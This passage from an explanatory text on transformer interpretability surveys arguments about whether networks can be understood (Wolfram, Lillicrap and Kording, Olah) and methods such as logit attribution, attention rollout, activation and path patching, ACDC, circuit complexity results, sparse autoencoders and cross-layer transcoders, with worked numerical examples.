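| A century of climate in half-hour steps | 100 × 365.25 × 48 | about 1.75 million |
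| One forward pass of a 12-layer transformer | 12 × 2 | 24 |
| The same transformer writing 10,000 tokens | 10,000 × 24 | 240,000 |

A single forward pass is very short by this measure, so its length can't explain why it is hard to follow. The enormous path counts came from the number of alternatives at each stage. A person could easily keep track of 24 stages if each involved only a few recognisable quantities.

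Layers receive information only from earlier layers, so a chain of influence in the 12-layer model can't exceed 24 steps unless the model writes a token and takes it back as input. Anyone can read that token, but it carries very little of what the network computed to produce it.

The comparison leaves out how much happens in each step. A half-hour step updates the whole modelled atmosphere, and one MLP stage involves thousands of neurons, so the two kinds of step aren't equivalent. HadCM3 also applies the same equations at every step, so someone who has learned the rule for one step knows it for all of them. Each of the transformer's 24 stages has its own weights, although the model reuses these stages for every token.

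The ranking also depends on the language model. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so it takes 160 steps per token and would match the number of steps in the century-long climate simulation after about 11,000 tokens.

A long process can be easy to understand. A program that starts at zero and adds 1 a million times takes a million steps, but anyone can predict that it will end at a million. The number of steps is a serious obstacle only if there is no shortcut to the result.

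### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome in far fewer steps than running it takes. Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that trained networks rely on such processes, and that we therefore shouldn't expect a general explanation of how they work.

He starts from the observation that even very simple programs often behave in complicated ways. He argues that training searches a huge range of possible programs for one that does the job, and that nothing in the search favours programs a person could understand. Since most programs that work are complicated, training will nearly always find a complicated one. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those stones fitted.

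Wolfram supports this with a series of models, which he simplified as far as he could while keeping them able to learn. He began with an ordinary network of about 100 parameters and ended up with what he calls rule arrays. A rule array is a grid of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each row depends on the row above. In one version, every cell takes two inputs and applies either "And", which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, or "Xor", which gives 1 if exactly one is. The choice of rule at each cell plays the role of a network's weights. To train the array, a program changes the rule at one random cell at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

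One task was to find an array in which a pattern that starts from a single cell dies out after exactly 30 steps. In the run Wolfram describes, the program tried 1,705 changes, 780 of which contributed to the final array. That array solved the task, but Wolfram could see no recognisable mechanism in it. He also saw none in arrays that learned a numerical function over 50,000 changes.

He also compared what training finds with what a person would design. In a similar task with a different pair of rules and a target of 50 steps, a person can construct a simple solution by putting a single instance of one rule in the right place. Random changes normally miss this and find something messier. Another example is a function of three inputs known as rule 30, which a person can write as

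*output = left Xor centre Xor right Xor (centre And right)*

and lay out as an array whose workings are fairly easy to see. That array is considerably larger than the ones that training finds. In these models, then, readable solutions exist, but they take up more room and training has no reason to prefer them. Wolfram suspects that a requirement to be understandable would cost machine learning much of its power.

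But he says every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where a short description works. His example is a gas, which behaves smoothly on a large scale even though its molecules do not. He doesn't know whether we could learn anything we care about from the pockets in a trained network. Interpretability researchers only need to find pockets from which we can, so his argument allows for more success than its conclusion suggests.

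### Has anyone shown that networks are irreducible?

Wolfram doesn't prove irreducibility even for his minimal models. He says that training uses what "we can expect to be" irreducible processes, and his evidence is that the solutions look complicated and that he found no mechanism in them. Some of the mess may also come from his method of training. When he began with a uniform array and always made the change that helped most, the program found what he calls a "mechanical" route to a solution of the lifetime task. (On the function-learning task, the same method usually got stuck.)

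The case is weaker still for large trained networks, because he didn't test any. It rests on an analogy between small arrays that learn one task through random changes and networks with billions of weights that learn from a large part of human writing. Irreducibility is also most naturally a claim about how the work needed to predict a process grows as the process runs longer, whereas a forward pass always stops after a fixed number of steps. It might apply better to a model writing 10,000 tokens than to the single forward pass that produced "Austin".

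There is some evidence that trained networks have shortcuts, at least approximate ones. Søgaard notes that researchers have removed 19 out of every 20 parameters from some networks with only small losses in performance, so most of what those networks did didn't require the full computation. He also points out that this doesn't make them readable, since a network that started with a million parameters would still have 50,000.

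An irreducible computation can still be explained. Engineers design cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file into a short string of characters, so that there should be no way to predict the string without doing the computation, yet they can explain what each operation is for. A computation can also be predictable but have no explanation. If a program looks up answers in a table of random numbers, someone can predict its output instantly, but there is no reason why any particular answer is in the table. A proof that language models are irreducible would rule out a short account that predicts everything they do, but it would not rule out an explanation of their parts or of one answer.

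Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies Wolfram's idea to regulation. His *On AI "Black Boxes"* responds to a US Senate document that suggested transparency and explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. He regards neural networks as "emergent orders", meaning organised systems that nobody designed, and says such systems are almost always inscrutable and computationally irreducible. If Wolfram is right, he says, there seems to be a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it. He expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, but warns that regulations that demand perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well".

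It is doubtful that a system can't be simplified just because nobody designed it. Ball's own examples of emergent order include crystals, which are very compressible because one small unit repeats throughout. His advice on regulation might still be sound, since it assumes only that *perfect* explanations are too much to ask. People can't fully explain the outputs of the climate model HadCM3 either, even though they designed it.

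### Compressibility

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) are similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody at the time who felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog. They believe people can meaningfully understand something only if it has a compact description, so they ask whether a trained network has one.

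Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. A large number of cases can therefore have a very short description, which is encouraging for anyone put off by the number of paths through a network.

Go is a discouraging example. It has 10^1600 reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options for each, and nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing it well. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because useful knowledge about Go has a long tail, so any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

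They expect a network with broad, human-like abilities to be at least as hard to compress as one that plays Go, because much of what people know consists of unrelated details. For instance, no general principle would let you work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They also cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not easily get these networks below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

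They also don't think the comparison with gases helps. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. They make this point about brains, but a network's weights aren't interchangeable either. They advise studying how networks and brains learn instead of what they have learned, but accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

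This is a good argument against a short and complete account of a language model, but a weaker one against tracing a single answer. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia into a page, but a reader can look up Texas without reading the entry on balloons. Similarly, a network has to store fifty state capitals, but the two-step account of the Dallas prompt is short and could cover all fifty.

A Go move may be harder to explain than an answer about geography, because many small considerations can affect it. If most of a language model's answers are like that, explaining even one will take a long account. Whether most answers are like that is an empirical question, much the same as whether a few paths carry most of the signal or thousands each carry a little.

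### Missing concepts and compiled programs

Networks may look inscrutable only because we don't yet have the right concepts. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of observations and decides that the movements of the stars are inscrutable. Kepler used those same tables to discover the laws of planetary motion. The essay concludes that the movements seemed mysterious only because the astronomer didn't yet understand them.

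This is a reasonable reply to Wolfram, whose failure to see a mechanism in a rule array doesn't show that the array has none. But the reply doesn't establish that a mechanism exists. Kepler succeeded because the planets follow a few short laws, and the essay gives a reason to think that language models don't. It argues that any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, because it would have to represent so much of the world, and that this difficulty has little to do with matrices. Lillicrap and Kording would agree, and they take this as the reason to doubt that a compact account exists. The essay's claim that "everything can be understood" expresses hope, much like the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

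Olah (2022) gives a more practical reason for optimism in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He compares a trained network to a compiled program, which has been translated from readable code into machine instructions. The weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the contents of memory. Reverse engineers often manage to understand compiled programs, including ones as large as an operating system. They study the instructions, which are a finite description of what the program does on all inputs, rather than testing every possible input.

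A program can have a huge number of possible paths and still be readable. One with 60 independent yes-or-no checks in a row has 2^60 possible paths, about a billion billion, but a programmer can read it one check at a time.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because people wrote the operating system in a language with named variables. Compiling it discarded the names but kept much of the structure, so a reverse engineer knows that a readable version once existed. Nobody wrote a readable version of a trained network, and Wolfram's arrays suggest that a program can work without one.

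Olah's answer is to look for the variables. You can't interpret a line such as *y = x + 5* until you know what *x* and *y* stand for, and a weight likewise means little until you know what the activations at each end represent. He therefore thinks that dividing a network's activations into parts that people can understand separately is arguably the central task of the field. He expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and warns against hoping for short answers. Unlike the developers of HadCM3, who could choose their variables before they wrote any code, interpretability researchers have to look for variables in a network that has already been trained, without knowing for certain that they are there.

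Olah mentions one case in which people can avoid the search. In a transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, the mathematics is simple enough to describe every operation in terms of the input and output tokens, whose meanings people already know.

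## Tracing through attention heads and layers

Researchers can trace a good deal of what a transformer does through its existing attention heads, MLPs and neurons, without training anything new. Some methods need only a single forward pass, while others rerun the network thousands of times.

### Direct contributions

The simplest method uses the fact that the residual stream is a running sum. The network multiplies the final stream by a set of weights, W_U, to get the logits, so the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

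*logits = sum over heads of (head output × W_U) + sum over MLPs of (MLP output × W_U) + embedding × W_U*

In GPT-2 small this gives 157 terms, one for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and one for the embedding. A single forward pass provides all of them. Researchers usually look at the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento", because a part that raises both equally doesn't affect which is higher.

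This method, called direct logit attribution, misses any effect a part has through later parts. A head that moves "Dallas" to the last position in an early layer might be essential to the answer and still have a direct contribution of almost zero.

Direct logit attribution can also make parts look more important than they are. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) gives an example in a four-layer model, where some later parts erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose an early head writes something that only a middle layer uses, but that also happens to add 3 to the logit for "Austin". If a later head erases it, that head subtracts 3. Direct attribution would list one strong contribution for "Austin" and one against it, although the two cancel.

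### Attention rollout

By the later layers, each position holds a mixture of information from many tokens. A head in the sixth layer that attends to a position (that is, gives it a large attention fraction) may therefore pick up something that began elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow the fractions back to the original tokens. It averages them over all heads in a layer, and allows for the residual stream by assuming that half of the information at each position stays where it is:

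*A = 0.5 × average attention + 0.5 × identity*

It then multiplies these matrices together, layer by layer. For example, suppose a two-layer model reads "the key to the cabinets", and the last position gives "key" an attention fraction of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.4 in the second. The rest goes to the last position itself, and the "key" position attends only to itself. Halving the fractions gives 0.4 and 0.2. Information from "key" can move to the last position in the first layer and stay there in the second, which contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or stay at "key" in the first layer and move in the second, which contributes 0.2. The rollout score is the sum, 0.52. The matrix multiplication adds up the paths without listing them, just as a forward pass does.

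Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to see how much the prediction changed, then compared the resulting ranking of words with the rankings from raw attention and rollout. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

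Rollout needs only one forward pass and a little multiplication, but it ignores the MLPs and what the heads move. A head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. Because the fractions are never negative, rollout also can't represent paths that cancel each other out. It gives the same scores whichever output someone wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's internal state changes.

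### Path expansion

For a transformer that has attention heads but no MLPs, the sum over paths can include what each head copies. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write out this sum for models with one and two layers. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the logits of a one-layer model at position *i* are

*W_U W_E t_i + sum over heads h and positions j of (A^h_ij × W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j)*

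Here *t_i* is the token at position *i*, W_E holds the embeddings, A^h_ij is the fraction of head *h*'s attention that goes from *i* to *j*, and W_OV^h determines what the head copies.

The first term, the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can do little more than learn which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next one. For example, a head might learn that "keep … in" is often followed by "mind".

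Reading the weights in this form can reveal mistakes before the model makes them. A head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found errors of this kind.

Still, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of what one head copies has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model the way someone understands a large database, in that they fully understand the algorithm but can't keep all the content in mind.

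A second layer adds terms for its own heads and for pairs of heads:

*logits = direct path + first-layer heads + second-layer heads + pairs (h1, h2)*

When two heads act in sequence, the second passes on information that the first has moved. The pair's attention fractions are A^h2 × A^h1, and its copying weights are W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, of which 144 are pairs. To measure the pairs' combined effect, Elhage and colleagues reran the model a few times with the attention fractions held fixed, each time feeding in the head outputs saved from the previous run. This limits how many heads a path can go through. In their small model, removing all the pairs made little difference.

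But the expansion takes the attention fractions as given, and in the second layer they depend on the first layer's output. Explaining them requires expanding the attention scores as well. The query can come straight from the embedding or through any of the 12 first-layer heads, and so can the key, which gives another 169 terms for each second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues found that the most important interaction in their model was in these terms.

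### An induction head, step by step

That interaction produces induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Consider "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the model splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". The simplest mechanism works like this:

1. At "athan", a first-layer head attends to the token before it and adds a record that the previous token was "N".
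2. At the final "N", the induction head in the second layer computes a query that matches keys containing this record.
3. The match makes the induction head attend to "athan".
4. The head copies "athan" to the output, which raises its logit.

Information reaches the induction head along three paths. The first "N" affects its key through the first-layer head, the final "N" provides its query, and "athan" provides its value. A map of the induction head's attention would show a strong link from the final "N" to "athan", but not that this link depends on the first-layer head.

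The mechanism should work on any repeated sequence, including a meaningless one. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the expected positions. They later found a bug in the code that measured which heads interact. The corrected results still supported the mechanism, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

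Path expansion doesn't work for whole language models, because their MLPs are nonlinear and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Activation patching

Patching works on any part of a network, even if no one can write out that part's mathematics. A researcher can take two prompts that differ only in naming Dallas or Oakland, then run the Dallas prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the Oakland run. If the logit for "Austin" falls and the logit for "Sacramento" rises, the answer depends on that activation.

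For example, the ReLU version of the small network with inputs *a* and *b* outputs 4 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and 8 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. From the first run to the second, *h1* rises from 4 to 5 and *h2* from 0 to 1. Patching only the second run's *h1* into the first run gives 5, and patching only its *h2* gives 7, so *h2* accounts for three quarters of the difference in output.

Activation patching takes one forward pass for each of the two prompts and another for every activation tested. Testing every head and MLP in GPT-2 small takes 158 passes, or about 2,300 if the researcher tests each one separately at every position of a 15-token prompt.

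Patching only finds parts that behave differently on the two prompts. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so a head that recognises the word "capital" won't show up, even if it is essential. Replacing one head also has no effect if another can produce the answer without it, so patching can miss both. When patching does show that a part matters, it doesn't show the route by which that part affects the answer.

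### Path patching

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to individual routes. They explain it with a residual network of two blocks, whose output is

*f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. You can treat each appearance as a separate input, giving the real prompt to the paths you consider important and a different prompt to the others. If the output stays the same, the other paths don't matter, at least for those prompts.

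Exact agreement is rare, so they measure how much of the effect the chosen paths explain:

*proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only the other paths get the wrong prompt) ÷ (average change when all paths do)*

They used this approach to test the simple account of induction heads on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, using 100,000 passages of web text. They measured the change in the model's error on each token, counting the result when the induction heads received only wrong inputs as 0% explained. By this measure, the three paths in the simple account explained 28.2% of what the induction heads did.

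The account was too simple. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and pass on slightly altered copies of it, which the induction heads also seem to use. Adding these paths to the account raised the figure to 48.6%. The test is strict, since changes in opposite directions on different tokens don't cancel out. Even so, the result shows that a simple account of a mechanism can pass a test on random tokens and still leave out most of what the heads do on ordinary text.

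In larger models, researchers mostly patch one connection at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) does this with four forward passes. The first two record activations on the original prompt and on another prompt. The third runs the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its output on the other prompt and all other heads frozen, and records what reaches the part of the model being studied. The fourth inserts that recorded value and measures the model's output. The first two passes can be reused, so testing each further connection takes only two more, but a person still has to decide which connections to test.

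### Removing edges automatically

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated that choice in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value being passed with the value from another prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge.

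GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. Each head has three inputs (for its query, key and value), and each input can receive something from the embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. It is feasible to list all these edges, but not the network's paths, which number roughly 10^17 for a single token. ACDC needs at most about one forward pass per edge.

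Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should complete the year with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges (0.2%), few enough for a person to draw on one sheet of paper. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's result depends on the threshold and can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. If two edges can substitute for each other, ACDC may delete the one it tests first and then have to keep the other. ACDC also doesn't show what information the surviving edges carry. Each MLP is a single node in this graph, although it contains thousands of neurons.

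### Estimating the effects with gradients

Tens of thousands of passes are manageable for GPT-2 small but expensive for a large model. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate:

*estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient of the output with respect to that activation*

A single backward pass computes the gradients for every part, so the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. Edge attribution patching applies the same procedure to edges.

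In the toy network, the estimates for *h1* and *h2* are 1 and 3, which match the patching results. But the estimates can be wrong. If the replacement comes from a run with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, *h2* goes from 0 to 3. The gradient is 3, so the method predicts that the output will rise from 4 to 13. It actually rises to 15, because *k2* switches on partway and the gradient at the starting point doesn't include it. Integrated gradients can correct this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. The gradient is 3 for the first two thirds of the way and 5 after that, and the average gives the right answer. But each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

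Attention causes a similar problem. When an induction head puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change in that token's key barely changes the softmax output. Elhage and colleagues point out that the gradient could then make the token before the attended one look unimportant, even though the head would not have attended there without that earlier token.

Gradients make it practical to trace individual neurons in larger models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The method holds the nonlinear functions fixed at their effect on the prompt, traces back from the highest logits, and keeps neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the total. The paper reports that earlier work with this approach found the same two steps for the Dallas question as in Claude. Because the method blocks gradients through the queries and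 keys, it can show what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

### Information flow routes

All of these patching methods need a second prompt, and someone has to choose it. In 2024 Ferrando and Voita proposed an alternative in *Information Flow Routes*. At each position and layer, their method scores each part of the residual stream's running sum, including what was already there, by how close it comes to the whole:

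*score = size of the sum − distance between the part and the sum (or zero if that is negative)*

One tracing method gives each edge into a node a score, which is the size of the sum of all the vectors arriving there minus the distance between that sum and the vector the edge carries. Size and distance are measured by adding up absolute values. For example, if the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 1), the sum has size 5 and the vectors are at distances 2 and 3 from it. Their scores are 3 and 2, or 60% and 40% of the total. Starting at the last position in the top layer, a program keeps the edges whose share exceeds a threshold, then repeats the process from the nodes where those edges start.

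This method takes a single forward pass and works on any text. It also finds the parts that patching misses because they do the same thing on both prompts. But a part can make up much of the residual stream without affecting the answer. Like rollout, the method takes the attention fractions as given.

### A worked example: who gets the drink?

Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit found by hand, which is in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". To solve it, a model can find the two names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

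| Class | Heads | What they do on this prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also record the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", pick up this record and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
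| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" as well, but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little unless the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their metric was the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and they took replacement activations from similar prompts with three unrelated names. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output, which identified the name movers and the negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed a name's early representation through the heads' copying weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time.

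This left the question of why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the paths into their queries led to the S-inhibition heads. Without the usual signal from these heads, the name movers attended less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, which name it was. Tracing back one more step led to the induction and duplicate-token heads, and another step led to the previous-token heads.

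When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the original difference between the two logits. But they left the MLPs running, so their work shows how the heads interact but little about what the MLPs add.

### One task, several circuits

The prompts in that study varied in their wording and in whether the repeated name came first. Averaging over them assumes that the model solves each one in the same way. In February 2026, Franco, Tassis and colleagues tested this assumption in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They used 3,000 prompts with 15 wordings, each with the names in both orders, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

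One method explains why heads attend where they do. For each head that attends unusually strongly to a token, it splits the inputs to the attention score into many small signals, each from one earlier part of the model. It ranks the signals by integrated gradients and removes the highest-ranked ones until the attention falls below a threshold. It then moves back to the parts that produced those signals. This takes one forward pass of the model and no second prompt. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 92 nodes on average.

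Researchers found no single circuit for the task in any of the three models they studied. The circuits formed a few loose families. In GPT-2 small they grouped mainly by the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the circuits grouped only weakly by either.

In GPT-2 small, the signals that the name mover receives can depend on whether the answer is the first or second name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", so the name mover attends to "Kelly". The same signals can't pick out the answer in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because "Justin" is the first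 of the pair. There the name mover receives quite different signals, which relate to repeated structure more generally.

The families are not sharply distinct. In GPT-2 small, two circuits for prompts with the same name order differed on average 96% to 98% as much as two circuits picked from all the prompts. For Pythia circuits grouped by wording, the figures were between 78% and 92%. So a family's representative circuit is typical of the group, but it doesn't describe each prompt in detail.

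This doesn't overturn the original account. The typical circuits for both name orders include two of the original name movers and three of the S-inhibition heads. In separate tests, Franco and colleagues found that altering signals along the chain from previous-token heads to name movers affected performance much more than altering random signals. The heads seem to keep roughly the same roles across prompts, while the signals they exchange depend on the wording. Averaging may also explain why another team found that circuits from one gradient method varied greatly with the choice of prompts and settings.

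### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible circuit. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, which is too many to try them all. This raises the question of whether a more efficient algorithm could always find the best choice.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies networks made only of MLP layers and precisely defines many versions of the problem of finding a circuit. One version is to decide whether some circuit with at most *k* neurons gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. The paper proves that this version is NP-complete, like the problem of choosing neurons in an image classifier. Requiring the circuit to match on all inputs doesn't make the problem any easier. Many versions stay hard when the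 network has few layers or the circuit is small, and many are also hard to solve approximately.

These results concern the worst case. To prove that a problem is NP-complete, mathematicians show how to translate known hard puzzles into instances of it, which here means building networks whose weights encode those puzzles. Training probably doesn't favor such networks, but nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to analyze. Other NP-complete problems suggest that typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. For example, solving logic problems is NP-complete in general, but engineers routinely solve ones with millions of variables when they check chip designs.

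The proofs do rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network, though, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. When ACDC returns a circuit with 68 edges, the algorithm alone doesn't rule out that 50 would have been enough.

People who want to follow a computation may not need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to find a circuit that meets a weaker standard: it gives the right output and has at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. A program removes neurons from the network one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, and then puts the last one back. This takes at most one forward pass per neuron, but the remaining circuit might be almost as large as the network.

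## Choosing units that a person can read

A circuit can be correct and still be unreadable, because a neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls such neurons "polysemantic". For example, a trace might correctly show that one neuron raised the logit for "Austin", but a reader learns little from this if the neuron responds to Texas, rugby scores and closing brackets.

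### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations, so it can involve many neurons, and each neuron can take part in many features.

For example, suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, and the network must represent three features: Texas, basketball and quotation marks. It can represent each feature as a direction 120 degrees from the other two.

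| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Basketball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Quotation marks | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Texas and basketball | 0.5 | 0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair of numbers and adds the results. When only Texas is active, this gives a score of 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros, so the later layer detects only Texas, at full strength. When Texas and basketball are both active, each scores 0.5 and the third feature scores −1, so the later layer still detects the right two, but at half strength. When all three are active, the activations cancel out and the later layer detects nothing.

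The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each is active on one token in 100, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about three tokens in 10,000.

The units are harder to interpret one at a time. A value of 0.5 on unit 1 could mean Texas and basketball, Texas and quotation marks, or Texas at half strength. The edges are just as ambiguous. An edge with weight 2 leading out of unit 1 passes on 2 when Texas is active and −1 when either of the other features is, so no single description of its effect would be right.

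Superposition is still a hypothesis about large networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe it as an ordinary network approximating a much larger one in which each neuron has far fewer connections. If this is right, researchers could try to recover the larger network's units from the ordinary one, or train a larger, sparsely connected network from the start.

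### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover the features. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*features = ReLU(W_enc × (x − constant) + constant)*

*copy of x = W_dec × features + constant*

Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises having many features active at once. In the two-unit example, an SAE with three features could learn the three directions and turn (1, 0) into "Texas 1, basketball 0, quotation marks 0". Nobody specifies the concepts beforehand, so people label the features afterwards, mainly by reading passages where each one is active.

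An SAE shows what the activations contain at one place in the network, but not how the network computed them. If researchers put one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the MLP's neurons still sit between the two sets of features. Gao and colleagues say that an earlier attempt to build circuits from SAE features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

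A transcoder deals with this by standing in for the MLP. It reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out:

*a = activation function(W_enc × MLP input)*

*predicted MLP output = W_dec × a*

A per-layer transcoder does this separately for each MLP. One feature might activate when the residual stream contains "Dallas" and add a representation of Texas. Someone tracing the Dallas prompt wants to find computational steps like this one. Transcoders also make the edges between features simple to compute, as long as the attention fractions stay fixed.

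### Letting one feature write to many layers

Networks often seem to repeat or strengthen the same signal over several layers. Per-layer transcoders then show a separate feature in each of those layers, which makes the path longer without making it any more informative. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature still reads the residual stream at only one layer, but it can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

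*a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ × x^ℓ)*

*ŷ^ℓ = sum over ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ of (W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) × a^ℓ′)*

Here *x^ℓ* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a^ℓ* lists the activations of the features that read from that layer, and *ŷ^ℓ* is the predicted output of its MLP. JumpReLU is a ReLU that gives zero until its input passes a threshold. For the third layer, the second equation becomes

*ŷ³ = W_dec^(1→3) a¹ + W_dec^(2→3) a² + W_dec^(3→3) a³*

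so the prediction combines features from all three layers.

A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of reading and writing layers. With *L* layers, features in the first layer need *L* decoders, features in the second need *L* − 1, and so on down to one for the last layer, for a total of *L*(*L* + 1)/2. Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied an 18-layer research model with no MLP in its first layer, so its transcoder covers 17 layers and needs 17 × 18 ÷ 2 = 153 decoders, while per-layer transcoders would need 17.

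Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures how far the predictions are from the outputs *y^ℓ* of the real MLPs:

*L_MSE = sum over layers of ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²*

The second penalises active features:

*L_sparsity = λ × sum over layers and features of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ × a_i^ℓ)*

In this formula, ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the combined size of feature *i*'s decoder weights, and λ and *c* are constants the researchers choose. Without the size term, training could lower the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its decoder weights to compensate.

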